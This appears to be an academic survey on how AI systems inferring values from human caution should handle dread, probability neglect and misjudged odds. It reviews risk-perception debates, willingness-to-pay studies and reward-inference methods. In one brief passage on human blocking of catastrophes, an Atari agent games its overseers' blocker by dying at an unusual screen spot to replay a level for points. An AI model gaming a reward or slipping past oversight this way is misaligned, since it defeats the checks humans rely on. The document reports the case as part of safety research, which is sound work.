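Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Leaving out an exception after seeing the results can make a pattern look stronger than it is, but the agreement among the other five is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the order in each task were random, the chance that any five of the six models would keep the same order in all three tasks would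 be at most 1 in 2,400.

The meaning of this result is less certain. Suppose two models treat every patient identically, but the second gives higher risk scores, such as 60 where the first gives 40. Any given score then corresponds to a milder case for the second model, so that model will seem less cautious. A model that consistently gives high scores would therefore appear to have a consistent appetite for risk. Sun and colleagues also asked the agents for factual estimates, such as how far the wind was pushing the drone, but did not analyse them. Those estimates might have shown which models assessed the danger correctly.

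The ratings also combine how likely harm is with how bad it would be, so a rating of "danger" could reflect p, w and L in the one-step model at once. The method can show that two models respond differently to the same reported danger, but not that one of them treats an injury as worse.

The average height of the curve wouldn't reveal probability neglect either. An agent that always chose category 3 would score 3, and so would an agent that chose 5 when it saw no danger and moved steadily down to 1 as the danger rose. Only the steepness of the curve would show that the first agent ignores the danger. Steepness was much less consistent than attitude, because the models' ranking by steepness changed from task to task. A model that responds well to changes in a patient's condition may not respond equally well to changes in the wind.

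A better test for inherited dread would compare two hazards with the same odds and the same injury. For example, a model could control a simulated robot arm near a pipe that might leak either steam or a radioactive liquid. The experimenter would tell the model that the two leaks were equally likely and would cause the same burns and no lasting illness. If the model accepted three times the delay to avoid the radioactive leak, it would be acting as if the same burn were worse when radiation caused it. The experimenter could then change the odds to see whether the model's caution changed with them.

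#### A narrow range of attitudes

The people in the experiment ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models fell in a narrow band near the human average. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback averages many people's preferences. If so, a model would lose the differences between individuals but keep any dread most of them share.

Some of the narrowness comes from comparing so few models with so many people. If attitudes follow a bell curve, six people picked at random will on average span about half the range that 100 people do. The experiment included no base models, so it can't show what feedback changed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone can't show whether a model's attitude comes from its training text, its design or the feedback it received.

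### How post-training changes the resemblance to people

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions better isolates the effect of post-training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, did this with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. It contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They measured the probability each model assigned to each person's actual response.

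Base models were nearly always better at predicting people than their post-trained versions. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. These effects are small, but they appeared in all three model families studied (Qwen, Llama and Olmo). The gap has also grown in newer models. For instruction-following versions of Qwen, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.13 in the third and 0.16 in version 3.5.

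This may be partly because post-trained models give less varied answers than people do. Lower variety can't fully explain it, though, because the models' single most likely answer also matched people's responses less often. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may capture people's mental shortcuts and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

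If probability neglect is one of those biases, post-training might make a model weigh odds better than the people who wrote its training text. But the results cover psychology experiments in general, not judgements of danger, and a model can differ from people in either direction. Most of the models Zhou and colleagues tested had been through post-training, and the models rated health risks as more serious than people do. Their developers may have rewarded them for warning users, which would raise the ratings even as the models got better at calculating with probabilities.

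Further training can also make a model respond more like people. Centaur, a language model trained on an earlier and smaller collection of psychology experiments, predicted human responses better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations, even on tasks it had not seen in training. Training a model on people's choices about hazards could presumably teach it their errors too.

Predicting individuals is much harder. Binz and colleagues gave models information about each participant, such as age, gender, nationality, education and answers to questionnaires. This changed the models' fit very little, by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. A model that predicts how people in general react to a robot arm may therefore do little to help judge whether a particular worker is slowing it down out of unusual fear.

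## Arguments over whether dread is a mistake or a value

A designer who could measure exactly how much a worker dreads a robot arm would still have to decide whether to correct for it. If the dread comes from a false belief about the arm, the system should not learn it. But the worker might have the facts right and mind some kinds of harm more than an accident statistician does. Correcting for the dread would then replace the worker's values with the statistician's. The designer therefore has to decide what the true severity includes before calculating the distortion factor.

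Suppose a region can afford only one of two road safety schemes. One would prevent 50 car crashes that each kill one person, and the other would prevent one coach crash that kills 50. Residents would pay three times as much for the coach scheme. A learner that assumes the residents know the facts, and that the harm of a crash is the sum of the harm of each death, will infer that dying in a coach is three times as bad as dying in a car.

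### Slovic's case for a richer idea of risk

In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with those of its own experts. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, reports that the public's top health concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts rated as a high concern. The public put indoor radon near the bottom, while the experts rated it high. The agency noted that its spending seemed to follow the public's list.

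The psychologist Paul Slovic, who co-wrote much of the survey research on dread, attributes gaps like this to different ideas of risk rather than to public confusion. He thinks experts mostly count expected deaths, while other people also ask whether those exposed agreed to the risk and can control it, whether it is shared fairly, whether it could kill many people at once, and whether it threatens future generations. Sunstein quotes his claim that the public's idea of risk is "much richer than that of experts". Slovic calls the two outlooks "rival rationalities" and wants each side to respect the other.

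On this view, the residents could know every relevant statistic and still prefer the coach scheme. Coach passengers can't steer or brake, and the 50 dead might all come from one village. These may be good reasons to pay more, but they concern how the deaths come about, and the learner has attached the extra weight to coaches. It would therefore pay three times the usual amount to save a coach driver alone on an empty road, where neither reason applies.

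### Sunstein's reply

Sunstein doubts that the surveys show what Slovic thinks they do. Researchers chose the characteristics and asked people to rate hazards on them, so people who already thought a hazard was large may have given it high scores on every characteristic. Consent and fairness also don't easily explain the rankings. In one list of 90 hazards, smoking came 9th and marijuana 85th. A simpler explanation is that people think smoking kills far more users. However, mistaken death counts can't fully explain people's ratings, since the potential for catastrophe also affected them.

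Margolis also opposes the idea that ordinary people simply have a richer understanding in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*. As Sunstein summarises his theory, people become alarmed when they notice a hazard but not what they would lose by removing it. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts considered the risk small. The parents turned against the work when it closed schools for weeks. In the one-step model of care, they had at first treated the cost of care, k, as almost zero. A learner that used the true cost would have greatly overestimated how bad they thought asbestos was. The residents in the road example might also lose interest in the coach scheme if they heard that it would cancel half their coaches.

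Sunstein also finds the survey terms too vague. "Dread" explains nothing if it only means that people are afraid, so he suggests reserving it for deaths preceded by a lot of suffering. "Voluntary" is also unclear, since smokers may be addicted and commuters may have no alternative to driving. He would instead ask whether people know about a risk and how hard it would be for them to avoid it. These questions are also more useful to a designer, who could check the answers.

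Sunstein's objection is strongest where people ignore the odds. In his essay on probability neglect, he argues that people who consider how bad an outcome is, but not how likely, are thinking less clearly than experts rather than using a rival form of rationality. But he accepts that "some of the time ordinary people care, rationally, about values that experts disregard". In the earlier review he calls experts who look only at the number of lives "genuinely obtuse", and he thinks it reasonable to pay special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, cause unusual suffering or mainly affect children.

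Sunstein and Slovic therefore agree on many of the values, and disagree mostly about how much of people's fear those values explain. The Environmental Protection Agency gave two of the values a small weight in one version of its calculations on arsenic in drinking water, adding 7 per cent to the value of avoiding the harm because the exposure was involuntary and uncontrollable. Starr's accident statistics had suggested a factor of 1,000 for involuntary risks.

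### One disaster or many separate deaths

Avoiding catastrophe is the value that matters most in the coach example. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, isolates it by imagining two versions of a risk to 1,000 people. In one, each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. In the other, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies, and otherwise no one does. Each person's risk is the same in both versions, as is the expected toll of one death.

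Someone might still prefer the separate risks because they think it worse for many people to die from a common cause, or because they dislike having one draw decide everybody's fate, with no one able to influence it. Linnerooth-Buyer says that economists usually accept the dislike of large death tolls as consistent with rational choice, but that critics find it unethical because it seems to value lives more when people lose them together. She thinks the dislike of a shared fate is easier to defend ethically, though people too often call it irrational.

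The ethical criticism is serious. Residents who pay three times as much for the coach scheme treat 50 deaths at once like 150 separate deaths. A planner who applied their preference consistently would let 149 people die in separate crashes to prevent 50 deaths in a coach crash. Linnerooth-Buyer quotes Lichtenstein and colleagues, who thought public decision makers had a moral obligation "to save as many lives as possible".

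Fifty deaths in one village can also do damage that fifty scattered deaths do not, for example by closing the school or leaving nobody to run the farms. A planner can count that damage without valuing any of the lives more highly. If this damage explains the residents' preference, the preference should weaken when the coach passengers are strangers from fifty different towns.

Cost-benefit analysis normally treats each person as the best judge of their own welfare. Linnerooth-Buyer argues that overruling the residents to save the most lives fits this assumption only if people care about nothing except survival. Similarly, a system designed to learn people's values can correct the residents' factual mistakes, but it needs some further justification for correcting how they feel about disasters.

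### Fear as an expression of values

The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks both sides have given too little attention to what hazards mean to people. His paper *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* contrasts three theories. In the "rational weigher" theory, people add up advantages and disadvantages, and their emotions follow from the result. In the "irrational weigher" theory, which he associates with Sunstein, emotion is an error-prone shortcut. Kahan defends a "cultural evaluator" theory, in which emotion helps people see what their values require of them. He borrows from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, for whom grief is an accurate judgement about the death of someone the griever valued, so that a person who felt nothing would be missing something true about their loss.

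The related theory of cultural cognition holds that people tend to adopt factual beliefs about an activity's dangers that express their opinion of it. For example, residents who see the private car as a symbol of independence might resist evidence that driving is dangerous, and so see more need for the coach scheme. Their willingness to pay would then partly reflect a view about how people should live.

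Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing such perceptions as failures of reasoning. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* reports Sunstein's reply that cultural cognition results largely from people's limited capacity to reason, rather than being an alternative to it. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, also see a case for Sunstein's side, suggesting that the best defence of expert analysis may be that it keeps the law out of divisive conflicts over whose vision of society should win.

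Much of this dispute is about what makes a law legitimate, which is also the subject of *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017). A government may have good reason to respect a fear that rests on a factual mistake, but there is less reason to build that fear into a robot's estimate of how bad a collision is. Suppose a worker slows the robot's arm because robots represent the loss of skilled jobs, and this makes collisions seem likelier than they are. The worker's commitment to jobs is real, but a system that interprets it as a judgment about how severe collisions are will treat a minor bump as a disaster, without protecting anyone's job.

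### Fear as a harm

Fear is unpleasant whether or not the feared event happens, so it is arguably a harm in itself. Sunstein notes that some people refuse to fly even though they admit the risk is tiny, partly because they do not want to feel anxious during the flight.

The traveller who drove instead of flying after September 11 may have valued a death in the air at the ordinary $14.2 million. Driving would still make sense if avoiding several hours of terror was worth about $231 to the traveller. If the terror is left out, the choice seems to imply that a death in the air was as bad as losing almost $3 billion.

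Fear can be added to the one-step model. Let F be the cost of the fear a worker feels during a pass of the robot arm with no care, measured in seconds of delay, and suppose each level of care halves the fear as well as the chance of a collision. A worker who knows the odds, p, and gives the loss, L, its true weight will choose care as if trying to reduce p·L + F. A learner that ignores fear will infer

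inferred L = L + F / p

If the true loss is 1,000 seconds and the fear is worth 100 seconds, the learner infers a loss of 2,000 seconds when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10, and 101,000 seconds when it is 1 in 1,000. This looks very much like probability neglect, although the worker has made no mistake about the odds.

A robot should represent fear separately from injury. An arm that swings quickly past people may frighten them even if it can't hit them, and slowing it down would do them some good. The same arm in an empty building frightens nobody. If the robot counts fear as part of a collision's severity, it will slow down in the wrong places.

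Counting fear can also make an unjustified alarm seem justified. Sunstein relates Slovic's point that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant harmed nobody but imposed enormous costs through stricter rules, reduced use of reactors and public opposition. These costs were real, but they came from people's reaction, and an analyst who counts them as a reason to fear reactors would be treating the effects of fear as grounds for it. Accurate information might reduce the fear at a much lower cost, but a learner that treats present fear as fixed would miss that option.

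### What people will pay to prevent dreaded deaths

Economists have looked for evidence of dread in how much people will pay to prevent different kinds of death, and governments have already acted on the idea. *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (McDonald, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 2001 Britain's workplace safety regulator valued preventing a death at about £1 million and preventing a cancer death at twice that. The European Commission recommended a cancer premium of 50 per cent.

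The surveys they review disagree about whether the premium exists.

| Survey | Delay before the cancer appears | Value of preventing a cancer death, where a road death is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1996 | None mentioned | No significant difference |
| United States, 2008 | 5 years | 3 |
| United States, 2008 | 25 years | 1.5 |
| United States, 2010 | 1, 10 or 20 years | No significant difference |
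| Italy, 2010 | 0 to 10 years | 1.84 |
| Czech Republic, 2011 | 0 to 10 years | 2.55 |
| United States, 2014 | 10 years | 1.21 |

The 2014 figure comes from *Assessing Whether There Is a Cancer Premium* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2014), which surveyed a large, nationally representative sample. Three studies of people's actual choices, mostly based on house prices near sources of cancer risk, found no premium.

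Some of the disagreement probably comes from the delay. McDonald and colleagues propose that the value of preventing a cancer death, relative to a road death, is

(1 + x) / (1 + r)^(T − t)

Here x is the extra weight people give to the illness and dread, r is the rate at which they discount each year of delay, and T − t is how many years later the cancer death comes. If x is 1 and r is 5 per cent, a cancer death is twice as bad as a road death at the same date. If it comes 10 years later, it is 1.2 times as bad, and if it comes 25 years later, it is 0.6 times as bad.

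McDonald and colleagues tested this with 157 people in Newcastle upon Tyne. Each question asked people to accept a rise of 50 in 60 million in one of two risks of death. The researchers then raised the chosen risk further until the person switched to the other. Someone who switched at 500 in 60 million considered the death they had first avoided ten times as bad as the one they had chosen.

People treated a cancer death after a year of illness as more than nine times as bad as a road death at the same date. When both deaths followed only one or two weeks of illness, there was no significant difference, so the word "cancer" alone did not produce the gap. People also gave less weight to later cancer deaths. They treated a cancer death 10 years away as about as bad as a road death in the coming year, and a cancer death 25 years away as only 0.28 times as bad as a road death the year after next.

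The directions of these effects are more convincing than their sizes. People rated a cancer death after a year of illness as eight times as bad as one on the same date after six months. It is hard to believe that six more months of illness matter that much more than dying, and some people may have named a large number whenever one option was clearly worse. The comparison with two weeks of illness also leaves part of the question open, because someone ill for two weeks has little time to dread dying.

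If the premium mostly reflects illness, it isn't a distortion, since a year of pain before death makes the outcome worse and should count towards its severity. The discount for delay is more troublesome, because a learner that ignored it would conclude from workers' casual handling of a carcinogen that cancer is a fairly mild harm. It is debatable whether people who discount their own deaths in this way are expressing a preference or being short-sighted.

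These ratios also suggest that values can explain only so much. Even the factor of nine is far below the factor of more than 200 that the frightened traveller's choice implied between deaths in the air and deaths on the road. Since both kinds of death are usually quick, a long illness can't account for any of the difference between them.

### Sorting the distortions

Sunstein suggests that policy should include people's values to the extent that they survive reflection. A system that learns values from behaviour could use the same test. If residents pay more because they think coach crashes are three times as common as they really are, their belief is wrong whatever commitment lies behind it, and most would want to know.

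Insensitivity to probability is also a mistake when people know the odds. A region might pay the same to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a coach crash as to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance. But if it could afford to remove only one of them, almost everyone would choose the larger.

Worst-case reasoning is easier to defend when nobody can estimate the odds. Sunstein accepts that people may then be right to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This could justify great caution about the first machine of its kind, but not about coaches, which have decades of accident records. However, rejecting the new machine also has a worst case, such as continued injuries to workers using the old one. People can reasonably disagree about how rough an estimate must be before they should treat the odds as unknown.

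None of these arguments gives much support to growing used to danger. An operator may worry less about the arm after learning that it is safer than it looked, which corrects a belief. If the operator has merely stopped noticing the danger, they may feel better, which counts for something if fear is a harm, but a collision would injure the colleague just as badly as before.

| Source of extra or missing care | Error or value | What remains disputed |
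|---|---|---|
| False belief about the odds | Error | Whether the law should still respect a commitment behind the belief |
| Similar care whatever the odds | Error where the odds are known | When to treat the odds as unknown |
| Growing used to danger | Error about the injury | Whether feeling calmer counts as a benefit |
| Many deaths at once | Possibly a value | Whether it can justify a higher total number of deaths |
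| No consent or control | Probably a value | How much extra weight it deserves |
| Suffering before death | Value, and part of severity | Its size, and how far delay offsets it |
| Fear itself | A real harm, separate from injury | Whether to reduce the hazard or inform people |
| Dislike of what the hazard represents | A value, but about something else | Who should decide when cultures conflict |

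A single act of caution can combine several of these. The residents' factor of 3 might come from believing that coach crashes are 1.5 times as common as they really are, and from giving twice the usual weight to deaths that happen together. A designer who accepts the extra weight for disasters should then divide the learned severity by 1.5, because dividing by 3 would remove the value as well as the mistake.

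## Methods for correcting severity learned from caution

Before dividing a learned severity by 1.5, a designer needs to know that people overestimate the odds by that factor. This has to come from information such as people's answers to questions, harms of known size, accident records or a written safety standard. More recordings of the same people won't help, because a mistaken belief about the odds and a genuine value can lead to the same care.

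### Asking people what they believe

Suppose the worker who takes 12.4 levels of care around a colleague says that 80 in 100 careless passes of the robot arm would hit someone, while tests with a dummy show that only 10 would. The worker overestimates the probability eightfold, so the designer divides the inferred loss of 8,000 seconds by eight and gets the correct 1,000. *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters* (2023) explains that a model of someone's decisions can use their stated probability directly when the event either happens or doesn't. Measuring beliefs about a quantity, such as how hard the arm would hit, takes more questions.

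Work by the psychologist Elke Weber suggests that beliefs explain much of the difference between cautious and bold people. Fox-Glassman and Weber give her formula:

risk taking = perceived benefit − b × perceived risk

Here b is the person's attitude to perceived risk, meaning the extra benefit they need to accept one more unit of it. Two workers may move the arm at different speeds because they disagree about the benefit of speed, disagree about the risk, or have different values of b.

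Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked students how likely they were to do various risky things, and how risky and beneficial each seemed. Students were not consistently bold or cautious across areas of life, and women seemed more cautious than men in every area except social risks. Both patterns were associated with differences in perceived risk and benefit rather than in b, the attitude towards perceived risk. The paper also cites research finding that entrepreneurs differ from other managers in being too optimistic about risks, not in liking risk more.

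Weber and Hsee, in *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception, but Cross-cultural Similarities in Attitudes*, asked 283 students in China, the United States, Germany and Poland how much they would pay for 12 risky investments. The Chinese students' prices made them look less averse to risk than the Americans, mainly because they saw the investments as less risky. Weber and Hsee suggest that Chinese students could expect their families to help after a large loss, which would make the same investment less dangerous for them. Both groups may therefore have been right about their own risk, and a designer who corrected such a gap would be removing an accurate belief.

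Designers can't apply Weber's formula to severity unchanged. These studies measure perceived risk with a single rating, which can reflect both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. Dividing out that rating would remove some of the severity, so designers have to ask about probability alone.

Even then, the answers are unreliable. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) points out that differences between people's survey answers may partly reflect noise rather than different beliefs. This noise doesn't average out when the learner divides by the stated probability. Suppose all workers act as if the chance of a collision is 10 per cent, but half of them say 5 per cent and half say 20. The learner will infer losses of 2,000 and 500 seconds, which average 1,250 instead of 1,000. Workers may also misstate their beliefs on purpose, for example to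 avoid seeming nervous in front of a supervisor. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that choices alone can't reveal beliefs, so the designer can't detect a false answer just by watching the worker.

Dividing out a worker's beliefs about the odds does not remove the effect of dread. A worker who knows the odds but gives a collision eight times its weight will answer "10 in 100", and the learned severity will stay at 8,000. The designer can then treat the remaining factor of eight as a question about values. The method is less useful when someone states the right odds but ignores them, or when an operator feels safer after several near misses but can still quote the accident rate.

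A worker's bias can even be useful once the designer knows what it is. Hong and colleagues mention research in which knowing the type of bias let a learner infer rewards better from a biased demonstrator than from an optimal one. The one-step model shows how this could happen. If one careless pass in 10,000 causes harm, a worker who has the odds right takes no care unless the loss exceeds about 1,440 seconds, so the learner can infer only an upper limit for smaller losses. A worker who overrates the odds eightfold starts taking care at about 180 seconds. For losses between those two figures, the learner can measure the loss only from the second worker's behaviour.

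### Calibrating on harms of known size

A designer can also measure the distortion factor directly, without modelling the psychology behind it. Suppose a workshop has several hazards that cause minor injuries. These injuries happen often enough that workers know what they are like, and the designer has good estimates of how bad they are. The learner infers the severity of each hazard from how careful people are around it.

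| Hazard | Known severity | Severity inferred from care | Distortion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise from a swinging door | 50 | 420 | 8.4 |
| Cut from a metal edge | 100 | 760 | 7.6 |
| Pinched finger | 400 | 3,300 | 8.3 |

The inferred values are about eight times too high. If the learner infers 4,000 for another hazard of the same class, the designer divides by eight and gets 500.

Calibration corrects for everything in the distortion factor at once, so the designer doesn't have to know whether a factor of eight comes from overestimated odds, dread, a wrong figure for the cost of care, or a mixture. For the same reason, if the "known" severities leave out something that people reasonably care about, calibration will remove that value along with the mistakes.

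The designer already knows how bad the injuries from the three hazards in the table are, so there is no need to learn this from behaviour. The designer can use these known severities to calibrate the estimate for the fourth hazard, whose severity is unknown, just as a shopkeeper can test a scale with a few known weights before using it to weigh other goods.

However, a correction that works for one set of hazards may not work for others, and the hazards that designers most need to learn about are usually rarer and worse than the ones they can calibrate on. Probability neglect makes this a serious problem. Suppose people act as if every accident had a 1 in 10 chance. The learner will overestimate severity tenfold for accidents with a true chance of 1 in 100, and a thousandfold for accidents with a true chance of 1 in 10,000. A designer who calibrates on the more common accidents and divides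 by ten will still overestimate the severity of the rarer ones by a factor of 100.

Overconfidence in precautions causes an error in the other direction. In the earlier example, workers thought each level of care cut the risk to a quarter, so the learner inferred a loss of 54 seconds when the true loss was 1,000, and about 1,700 when it was a million. Calibrating on the smaller loss multiplies both estimates by about 18.5, which raises the larger one to only 31,000 seconds, still 32 times too low.

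Designers can test for such errors by holding back some known hazards. They could calibrate on bruises and cuts, predict the severity of a broken wrist, and compare the prediction with its known severity. If the prediction is five times too high, they should expect an error of at least that size for an unfamiliar machine that could kill someone. Calibrating on hazards that people dread about as much as the one being estimated may also help, since a correction factor measured on bruises is unlikely to hold for radiation.

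### Learning the bias from tasks with known rewards

A single divisor can't describe a bias that changes with the situation. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the whole process by which a demonstrator turns values into actions. They simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties and a move could slip sideways. They trained a neural network on 7,000 grids with known rewards to predict what the demonstrator would do. They then took the demonstrator's behaviour on 1,000 more grids and searched for the rewards that would make the network predict it.

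Two of the simulated biases resemble misjudged risk. An overconfident demonstrator overestimates the chance that a move will have its most likely result, and so takes risks. An underconfident one makes the opposite mistake and takes long detours. The table shows the share of the maximum possible reward that an agent earned when it planned with the inferred rewards.

| Demonstrator | Learner assumes perfect choices | Learner assumes noisy choices | Learner learns the bias |
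|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% |
| Underconfident and noisy | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| Average of all 12 demonstrators | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

Learning the bias worked best on average, mainly because it never failed badly. But for each of the four demonstrators who misjudged the odds, one of the simple assumptions did at least slightly better. This is weak support for using the method on misjudged danger, although a designer wouldn't know in advance which assumption to pick.

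The neural network also introduced errors. When the demonstrator was unbiased, a learner that used exact planning calculations earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum, while one that learned how the demonstrator planned earned 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

These scores are a poor measure of learned severity in any case. Shah and colleagues observe that an agent can do well in these grids just by finding the best square and staying there. It could badly misjudge the penalties elsewhere and still score highly.

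*Supervised Reward Inference* takes a simpler approach. It trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, rather than learning how rewards lead to behaviour and then working backwards. The paper reports that this matched or beat the earlier method with every demonstrator on the same grids. It also worked in simulated robot tasks where the demonstrator consistently reached for the wrong place, because a network can learn to correct a consistent error.

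The approach needs a lot of data. In the main robot experiments, the network trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. On a task of picking up and placing an object, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.02, where 1 means reaching the goal. When the labels didn't cover everywhere the agent might go, the network sometimes learned rewards that the agent could exploit. Designers are least likely to have reliable labels for catastrophes.

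More data would not remove every ambiguity. *Supervised Reward Inference* proves that, under certain conditions, the network's estimate approaches the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour. Suppose half of the workers who take 12.4 levels of care face a loss of 8,000 seconds, and the other half face a loss of 1,000 seconds but overestimate the odds. If the network has no information that distinguishes the two groups, it will estimate 4,500 seconds for everyone, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

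Both methods also need people to have the same bias in training as in use. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different rules of thumb for different tasks. For example, someone may be bold in a cliff game played for points but timid beside a real robot arm.

### Building risk attitudes into the model

Designers can instead use what psychologists know about how people treat risk, as in the earlier driving-game experiment. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used simulated experts that gave extra weight to their worst outcomes. A method that inferred the whole spread of possible rewards learned better from these experts than one that assumed they cared only about the average reward.

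In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied prospect theory to a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. Simulated users compared pairs of robot actions, each with a range of possible results. Some users weighed results by their true probabilities, while others followed a version of prospect theory that also gives extra weight to losses. A learner that allowed for prospect theory made substantially better choices than one that assumed true probabilities when users followed the theory. It did worse when users weighed the odds correctly, because it had more parameters to estimate.

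Choices counted as better here if they were closer in value, by the user's own standards, to the ones the user would have made. A robot could therefore score well by copying a user's exaggerated fear of rare events, which a designer may want to correct, without recovering the severity of a collision. The experiment also had no human participants, so it can't show how well prospect theory describes real users.

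Tung and colleagues use this formula for the weight that a person gives to a probability p:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. With γ at 0.61, one of the values they used, a 1 in 100 chance gets a weight of 0.079 and a 1 in 10,000 chance gets 0.021. Suppose a worker pays $100 to remove either risk of the same injury. A learner that assumes true probabilities infers severities of $10,000 and $1 million. One that uses these weights, but leaves out prospect theory's other adjustments, infers about $1,300 and $4,800. The two estimates should be equal, but they still differ by a factor of about four, down from 100, because the worker ignored the odds completely and the weights correct for a weaker bias.

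The learner could try to estimate γ from the worker's behaviour, but it would have to see the worker face the same injury at different odds. Otherwise it can't tell whether the worker responds little to probability or considers the injury more severe. If γ falls to 0, every probability between 0 and 1 gets a weight of 0.37, which fits the two equal payments. But someone with those weights would see no point in halving a risk, so the model would predict that they either remove a danger completely or do nothing about it. Real workers who neglect probability may still slow the arm down by a habitual amount.

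Some people may not multiply outcomes by weights at all, as the drug experiments suggested. A designer should therefore compare several models of each person and treat the severity as uncertain if models that fit equally well give very different estimates of it.

### Accident records and considered judgements

A robot can learn severity from accident records and people's judgments of injuries, as well as from how people move around it. The records show what injuries collisions cause, and people can say how bad those injuries are without thinking about robots. De Font-Reaulx argues that many values depend on more basic ones in this way. For example, if someone values a flu vaccination only because it makes flu less likely, its value to them is the reduction in the chance of flu multiplied by how much worse it is to have flu than not to have it.

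Suppose that out of 10,000 collisions with a robot arm, 9,900 cause a bruise, 99 break a bone and one kills someone. If these harms are as bad as losing $100, $20,000 and $14.2 million, the average collision is as bad as losing about $1,700. The designer calculates this figure without observing how cautious people are, so habit and dread of robots can't distort it directly.

But the single death accounts for more than 80 per cent of the total. A record of only 5,000 collisions would have about a 61 per cent chance of containing no deaths, in which case the estimate would be about $300. Accident statistics are therefore most reliable for frequent, minor injuries, where designers need them least. A new machine may have no record at all.

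De Font-Reaulx also raises a problem with calculating values from other values. If the system uses a person's own beliefs about cause and effect, it will copy their mistakes. He asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to smoke only because they falsely believe it is harmless. In the robot example, the designer avoids this problem by taking the links between collisions and injuries from accident records and asking people only how bad the injuries are.

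*Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) describes a model in which people's answers about hypothetical choices can differ from their actual choices, because they misperceive the situation or report it inaccurately. Answers and choices depend on the same underlying traits, so each can provide evidence about the other. A designer could ask operators how likely they would be to slow the arm with a colleague two metres away, then compare their answers with recordings. The designer could then look more closely at situations where the two differ, though the difference alone would not establish which was right.

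When two sources have independent errors, a learner can combine them, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose the severity estimated from caution is 8,000, typically off by a factor of eight, and the estimate from accident records is 1,000, typically off by a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, the standard weights are 1 to 9, and the combined estimate is about 1,230. The calculation fails if the errors have a common cause. For example, the vision and language model in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* could fill gaps in the recordings, but if it learned about danger from people with the same fears as those recorded, the two sources would agree because they share a bias.

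### Having people label catastrophes

For the worst outcomes, a designer may not need an exact severity. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) relied on a person to identify and block catastrophic actions in three Atari video games. They declared certain outcomes catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched an AI agent learn to play and blocked any action about to cause such an outcome. A second system, the "Blocker", learned to imitate those decisions and then took over.

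When its catastrophic actions were blocked, the agent caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but faced no blocking never stopped causing them. In Pong, the penalized agent repeatedly lost what it had learned about how bad the catastrophe was. A robot may therefore need blocking even if its designer has found the right severity for a catastrophe.

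An early Blocker for Road Runner failed after the agent found an unusual place on the screen to die, which let it repeat the first level and earn more points. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

Labelling takes much longer when catastrophes are rare. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds to label each observation, and training the Blocker required 120 examples of catastrophes. About one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so labelling took around four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 would have been a catastrophe, and labelling would have taken 110 days.

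A label also records only that someone considers an action unacceptable, not how bad it would be. People who dread robot arms may label harmless movements as catastrophic, and people who have grown used to the arm may accept dangerous ones. Labelling works best when people can agree on a clear rule, such as never touching a person's head, and worst when the robot has to weigh one serious harm against another.

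### Choosing demonstrators and checking for drift

People are more likely to have the odds right if they regularly find out whether their judgements were correct. Collisions are too rare for an operator to learn much from them, but close passes may be common enough. If the arm comes within ten centimetres of somebody once in 50 passes, an operator who makes 2,000 passes has about 40 chances to learn. A designer could ask operators to predict how many close passes they will have next month, check the predictions against sensor data, and prefer recordings from the most accurate operators. An operator who predicts close passes well may still misjudge how many of them would end in an injury.

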